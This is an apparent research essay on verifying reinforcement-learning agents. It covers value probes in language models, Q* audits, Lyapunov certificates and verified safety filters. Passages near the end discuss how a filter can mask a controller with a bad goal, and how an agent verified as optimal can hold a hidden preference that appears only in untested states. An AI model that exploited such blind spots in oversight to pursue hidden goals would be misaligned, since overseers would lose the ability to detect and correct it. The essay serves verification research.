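Removing the neurons mostly damaged reasoning, which suggests that they do something more specific than keep the model running. But this doesn't show that the model uses them to compare possible next steps by value. The model might need them to do arithmetic, for instance, and their activations might predict success for that reason. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. The value neurons might also overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large, and removing those might do damage unrelated to value.

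The prediction target is nearly the same as that of a PPO critic in mathematics, but these tests compared the signal with the model's results, not with a critic from training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* comes closer to a direct comparison. Its readout of the policy's internal states predicts about as well as a separate value model the size of a language model. The policy's internal states therefore seem to contain much of what a critic would learn about a prompt's difficulty. But similar predictive performance doesn't show whether the policy uses that information to choose its words.

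Expected success is also different from preference. A model might be almost certain to complete a task correctly and still choose another when offered both. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures preference by offering two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and recording which task each model chooses to complete. The researchers computed a utility score for every task from these choices, then fitted a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it.

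A probe like this might only detect a task's topic, such as mathematics or fiction. The researchers therefore also tested whether the probe's output for a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's choices. They conclude that the direction represents an evaluation. This method involves no critic, and it bears more directly on what a model pursues than a prediction of success does, because it compares the probe's output with the model's own choices. The paper treats the preferences as depending on the persona the model has adopted, so a verifier would have to specify which personas a result covers.

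### What the two sides still dispute

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different agents. If a PPO policy runs alone, its critic has no direct control over its actions. Herd claims direct control only where an agent predicts outcomes and a critic rates them before it acts. If an agent does carry out whichever plan its critic scores highest, Turner's argument about PPO doesn't show that the critic is irrelevant. Turner's essay also treats the values as driving behaviour when it discusses value iteration.

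They still differ over which kind of agent matters most. Skade expects that AI will eventually depend more on reinforcement learning than current language models do, and Byrnes bases the case on how the brain appears to work. Turner suspects that the essay's main lessons also apply to agents that plan with a model, although the design would strongly affect which values they acquire.

A second dispute is whether a critic that scores plans would still control the agent's behavior as the agent became more capable. Long-range planning might come to depend on goals represented in the world model or the actor, with the critic just giving high scores to the resulting plans. Byrnes expects continued learning from reward to limit this. The Sokoban experiments show that training can build an evaluator inside a policy, and that the evaluator's ratings can differ from the reward. But no critic was scoring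 those agents' plans while they played, so the experiments can't show whether a critic or the internal evaluator would have controlled their behavior.

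## What would have to be verified instead?

A PPO or SAC agent acts without its critic, so a proof about the critic bears on the agent's behaviour only if engineers connect the two. They can check the actor's actions against a verified Q*, or prove a property of the actor and a value function jointly. They can also use the verified function to select or block actions in the deployed policy. Each approach can guarantee some property of the agent's behaviour, but the formal proofs so far cover only small systems.

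### Auditing the actor with Q*

Q* doesn't depend on the actor, so an auditor can use it to grade any actor. The shortfall of an action a in state s is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the return an agent gives up by taking a once and acting perfectly afterwards. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other.

The performance difference lemma turns these grades into an exact account of the actor's loss. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any two policies. If one of them is optimal, it becomes

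V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ))],

where the average runs over the states and actions that π itself produces. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof. On average, Q*(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁), so the sum on the right begins

V*(s₀) − r₀ − γV*(s₁) + γV*(s₁) − γr₁ − γ²V*(s₂) + …

Every V* after the first cancels. What remains is V*(s₀) minus the discounted rewards, and the average of those rewards is V^π(s₀).

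In the corridor with the coin on the left, the actor starts in cell 2, always goes right and never gets the coin. The audit gives these figures.

| Step | Cell | V* | Q* for going right | Shortfall | Discounted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.6561 | 0.1539 | 0.1385 |
| 2 onwards | 4 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | 0.0729 per step | 0.5905 in total |

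The discounted shortfalls add up to 0.9, the entire value available from the start. Almost two thirds of this loss builds up while the actor pushes against the wall, so an auditor who stopped after two steps would find only 0.31 of the 0.9.

Besides Q*, the auditor needs the actor's actions in cells 2, 3 and 4, the states that the actor reaches. Anyone who can run whole episodes could get the total loss more easily by subtracting the measured return from V*, but the audit also shows where the actor goes wrong and how much return each mistake loses. An actor that stood still in cell 2 would also lose 0.9, but it would lose 0.09 at every step before discounting.

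The audit works much less well with Q^π, the actor's own value function. The lemma then gives the loss as a sum of Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) over the states and actions of the *optimal* policy. In cell 2, Q^π is 0 for both directions, because an actor in cell 1 would turn round and walk right again. Going left has a higher value, of 1, only in cell 1, which the actor never visits. An auditor with a perfect Q^π who checked only cells 2, 3 and 4 would conclude that the actor had made no mistakes.

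Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. They recommend starting episodes from a more even spread of states. In the corridor, starting some episodes in cell 1 would reveal the problem.

An audit can work even if the verified function only approximates Q*. If the function is within ε of Q*, the error is at most 2ε in each shortfall and at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in the total, which is 20ε in the corridor. If ε is below 0.045, the audit would therefore still prove that this actor loses some return.

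### Audits with exact game solvers

Some games are small enough for a program to compute exact values. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* used a perfect Connect Four solver to grade AlphaZero agents. In 60 self-play games, 78.5% of the agents' moves were among the solver's best, and every game contained at least one mistake. In positions reached by random moves, the agents chose a best move in 33 of 56 cases (59%). The solver's scores favour faster wins, so some of the "mistakes" may have been moves that won more slowly.

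The same researchers also trained agents with the solver's best moves as an extra target. One of their games was Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces out of a rectangular grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. On a 10 × 11 board, these agents played 60 games against themselves and got all 793 graded moves right, so someone who audited only those games would have found nothing wrong. When started from random positions instead, the agents got 29 of 35 right.

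The lemma is exact only for the starting states the auditor chooses. If 300 episodes contain no mistakes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the actor makes a mistake in fewer than 1% of episodes, provided later episodes start the same way. In the corridor, 300 episodes with the coin on the right would contain no mistakes.

Exact values also require a lot of computing resources. Chess programmers have built tablebases, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used tablebases for up to six pieces to grade human moves. A seven-piece version took more than a hundred terabytes of storage, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces.

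### Certifying the actor and value function together

Engineers who don't have Q* can often still prove something useful about where a system ends up. For example, they may want a pendulum to settle upright. A Lyapunov function V is a continuous function that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0 for every state x except the target.

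Here f gives the next state, and π(x) is the action the policy takes in x. If such a function exists, the system approaches the target, much as a ball in a bowl loses energy and settles at the bottom. The condition contains the policy, unlike the Bellman equation for V*, so engineers who replace the actor have to check the condition again.

The same idea applies to the corridor, although it has separate cells instead of a continuous range of positions. With the coin on the right, the agent's distance from the coin falls at every step. With the coin on the left, the actor's first step raises that distance from 2 to 3, so the check fails. The distance from the right-hand end falls in both cases until the actor arrives, so a certificate based on it would be valid and would correctly describe where this actor goes. But with the coin on the right, as in training, both distances pass the check.

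Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so their value function J is the total discounted future cost. J seems a natural candidate for V because it is often zero at the target and positive elsewhere, but discounting means it doesn't have to fall at every step.

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) illustrates this with a system whose state is a single number x. Each step changes the state to x′ = 2x + u, where u is the control, and costs x² + u². Without control, the state doubles at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.2, the optimal control is u = −0.618x, so x′ = 1.382x and the state still grows, reaching about 25 times its initial size after ten steps.

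The value function is still exactly right. The optimal cost is J*(x) = 2.236x², which satisfies the Bellman equation. The cost of this step is (1 + 0.618²)x² = 1.382x², and the discounted cost from the next state is 0.2 × 2.236 × (1.382x)² = 0.854x², which add up to 2.236x². An engineer could correctly prove that J equals J* everywhere and that the controller acts greedily on it, and the state would still grow without limit.

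The controller would have to use u = −2x to bring the state to zero in one step, at a cost of 5x². Letting the state grow has a lower total cost under the stated objective, because the cost nearly doubles with each step but its weight falls to a fifth of its previous value, so later steps add little to the total. The controller has learned the stated objective perfectly, but that objective is the wrong one for designers who wanted x to settle at zero.

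The system is stable only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.5, the state shrinks by about 28% per step. A standard general method for proving stability, which adds a correction to J* and requires the sum to fall at every step, succeeds only above 0.809. Between 1/3 and 0.809, the system is stable but the method can't prove it, so failing to find a stability certificate doesn't prove that a controller is unstable.

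### Certificates for PPO and SAC agents

Long and colleagues relax the requirement that V must fall at every step. Their condition compares V now with a weighted average of V over the next M steps:

(1/M) Σᵢ σᵢ(x) V(xᵢ) < V(x),

where xᵢ is the state i steps later and the weights σᵢ average at least 1. The condition can hold only if V is lower than it is now in at least one of those M steps. The same argument then applies from that step, and so on. V may rise temporarily, but it must keep reaching new lows. In the one-number example, looking two steps ahead lowers the limit on γ from 0.809 to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

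To certify a trained agent, Long and colleagues add a second neural network to its learned value function as a correction, and a third network chooses the weights. They keep the agent's policy fixed, simulate it from many random states, and train the two new networks to remove violations of the certificate's condition. An inaccurate critic could still form part of a valid certificate if the correction made up for its errors, so this method doesn't require verifying the critic first.

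They applied it to two tasks. In one, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it back and forth until it stands upright. In the other, a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it.

| Task | Agents | Steps ahead (M) | Test states | States that met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Cart and pole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

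TD-MPC is the predecessor of the planner TD-MPC2. The researchers left PPO out of the second task because its policy failed to balance the pole from some starting states.

These results come from tests, and no solver checked every state. Finding no violations in 10,000 independent samples gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of pendulum states violate the condition. The tests also excluded a small region around the target, because reinforcement-learning policies often settle near the target instead of exactly on it. The tests therefore don't show what the system does inside that region.

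The formal proofs in the same paper concern different controllers. Long and colleagues trained these together with their certificates, without starting from an agent's learned value function, and then used a solver to check every state in a given region. The controllers had only two or four layers of eight units. The table gives the share of each region that the certificates covered, calculated from the volumes in the paper.

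| System | State variables | Requiring V to fall at every step | Looking three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a stronger motor | 2 | 7% | 16% |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 61% | 66% |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 3.8% | 4.2% |

A controller may work outside the certified region, but the proof doesn't cover it there. Looking further ahead enlarged the certified regions but made verification take longer. The researchers say that formally verifying reinforcement learning policies, along with learned weights and certificates, is still computationally difficult. They have not tried the method on systems as complex as humanoid robots.

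The certificates for PPO and SAC agents passed extensive tests but were not formally proved. Researchers have formally proved certificates only for small controllers that they trained for the purpose.

### Giving the verified function a veto

A safety filter sits between a controller, such as a PPO actor, and the machine it controls. It lets an action through if a verified value function shows that the next state is safe, and otherwise substitutes an action from a backup controller. The filter makes the value function part of the deployed policy, even if the actor itself never uses one.

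Many filters rely on reachability analysis, which studies the states a system can get into. Engineers write a constraint function h(x) that is positive when a state breaks the rules, such as when a car is too close to an obstacle. Unlike a value function that adds up rewards, the reachability value V(x) is the highest value h reaches from x onwards if the controller does its best to keep h low. If V(x) ≤ 0, the system can stay safe indefinitely from x.

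A learned network only approximates this function. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore check two properties for every state:

- Constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- Forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V is also at most 0 in the next state under a given policy.

The network can satisfy both properties without equaling the true reachability value, so the engineers can prove what they need without proving that the values are accurate. However, a network that output 1 in every state would also satisfy both properties, and it would declare no state safe. Yang and colleagues found that training on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified region, sometimes to nothing. Anyone reading such a certificate therefore needs to know how large the region is.

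*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* verifies a value network together with a backup controller and turns the pair into a filter. If the main controller proposes action u in state x, the filter applies the following rule:

- If V(f(x, u)) ≤ 0, carry out u.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's action.

A system that starts in the certified region is guaranteed never to leave it or break the constraint. The proof goes one step at a time. If the filter lets u through, it has already checked that the next state is in the region. If the backup takes over, forward invariance keeps the next state in the region. Every state along the way is then safe by constraint satisfaction. The proof assumes nothing about the main controller, so it holds whatever objective that controller pursues.

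The value networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. In the table, a state counts as safe if the backup controller, starting there, did not break the constraint for 100 steps. The times are averages for fine-tuning a network until a solver could verify it.

| System | State variables | Share of safe states certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 2 minutes |
| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 21 minutes |
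| Model racing car | 4 | 62% | 29 minutes |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45% | 33 minutes |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 29 minutes |

The researchers tested the car's filter in a physics simulator with randomly placed obstacles, sensor errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. The main controller collided in all five runs, and the backup controller on its own collided in four. With the filter, the car completed all five without a collision, and the filter intervened 58% of the time on average. A one-tenth-scale physical car then avoided six obstacles on a track the researchers had not used before.

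The backup controller collided in four runs, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed in those runs. If they had all held, the backup would have kept the car safe from any starting point in the certified region. The verified model, for example, keeps the free space on either side of the car constant, whereas obstacles change it. The proof also requires a neural-network model of the car under the backup controller to be exact throughout the certified region. The filtered car's five runs without a collision are therefore only experimental evidence, and they are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 45%. The filter in these tests also had an extra rule, outside the proof, to brake when the car was about to leave the region.

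### Filters that rate actions directly

The rule above needs a model of the dynamics at every step to predict where an action leads. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by learning a function Q(x, u) that rates actions directly. The filter permits an action only if its Q is at most 0. The proof requires that actions are permitted only in states that satisfy the constraint, and that every permitted action leads to a state with at least one permitted action. An agent that keeps choosing permitted actions therefore never breaks the constraint. Engineers still need a model of the dynamics for the proof, but not while the filter runs.

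Training alone doesn't produce such a function, because the usual training equation for Q includes a discount:

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), Q(x′, u′)},

where x′ is the next state and u′ the action taken there. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the current state satisfies the constraint by a margin of 1, so h is −1. An action leads to a state that breaks the constraint by 0.1, and the system stays there. The exact value of that action is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.01, so the filter would permit it. As in the example where x doubled, the value function is correct, but discounting makes it unsuitable for the guarantee the engineers want.

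Li and colleagues therefore continued training on counterexamples until a solver could prove that the two conditions held. They succeeded on four tasks, using networks that multiply information about the state by information about the action. With an ordinary network, the verified set of permitted states and actions was empty on all four tasks.

### Larger systems

Yang and colleagues report that verifying even a fairly small value network for a system with four variables can take more than two hours. For larger systems, engineers can accept a weaker or more local guarantee.

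In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) learn which states allow a system to reach a target safely despite disturbances of limited size. Their methods can certify a whole region in advance and states near the current one while the system runs. They tested them on a racing drone with 12 state variables. Because the property includes reaching a target, it describes more of what designers want than a rule against collisions. In the corridor, a requirement to reach the coin would rule out the actor's walk to the wrong end, which a rule against leaving the track would permit.

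Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. A learned safety value may differ from the safety that the learned backup policy achieves, so Tabbara uses conformal prediction to decide when the filter should switch to the backup. Conformal prediction turns errors on test cases into a threshold with a stated failure rate. The resulting guarantee covers the whole policy, including the switching.

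### What a guarantee about behaviour leaves open

Each of these guarantees relies on a description of how the world responds to actions. The rules of Connect Four give an exact description. Long and colleagues used simulators, and the racing car's proof used an approximate model that didn't allow for changing obstacles. If the description is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real system.

Engineers also have to state the desired property precisely. They can write down the distance between a car and an obstacle, or the angle of a pendulum. For a language model, the dynamics of generating text are trivial, since each step adds a token, but nobody has a formula that identifies every misleading answer. Even a robot's filter protects a vase only if someone includes the vase in the constraint.

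A safety filter may reveal very little about the controller behind it. The racing car's guarantee would hold even if the main controller were trying to crash, so the guarantee isn't evidence about that controller's goal. Filtering could even make a bad goal harder to notice, because the car's movements would look safe. Engineers can recover some of the evidence by recording the actions the filter rejects.

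Even proof that an actor behaves optimally doesn't identify its goal. Brown and colleagues point out that infinitely many reward functions can have the same optimal policy. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor gets 1 for the coin and 0.1 each time it steps into the right-hand end, and acts optimally for that reward. With the coin on the left, it goes straight for the coin from every cell, because even from cell 3, stepping back and forth at the right-hand end would earn only 0.1/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.53, compared with 0.81 for the coin. It also goes straight for the coin when the coin is on the right, so its behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is the coin. An audit with Q* would show no shortfall anywhere.

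In a corridor of ten cells, the two agents can behave differently. If they start next to the right-hand end and the coin is at the far left, eight steps away, the coin is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48. The agent that pursues only the coin still walks to it. The other can get 0.53 by stepping in and out of the right-hand end, so it does that forever instead. A proof covering every state of the five-cell corridor would not have revealed this preference.
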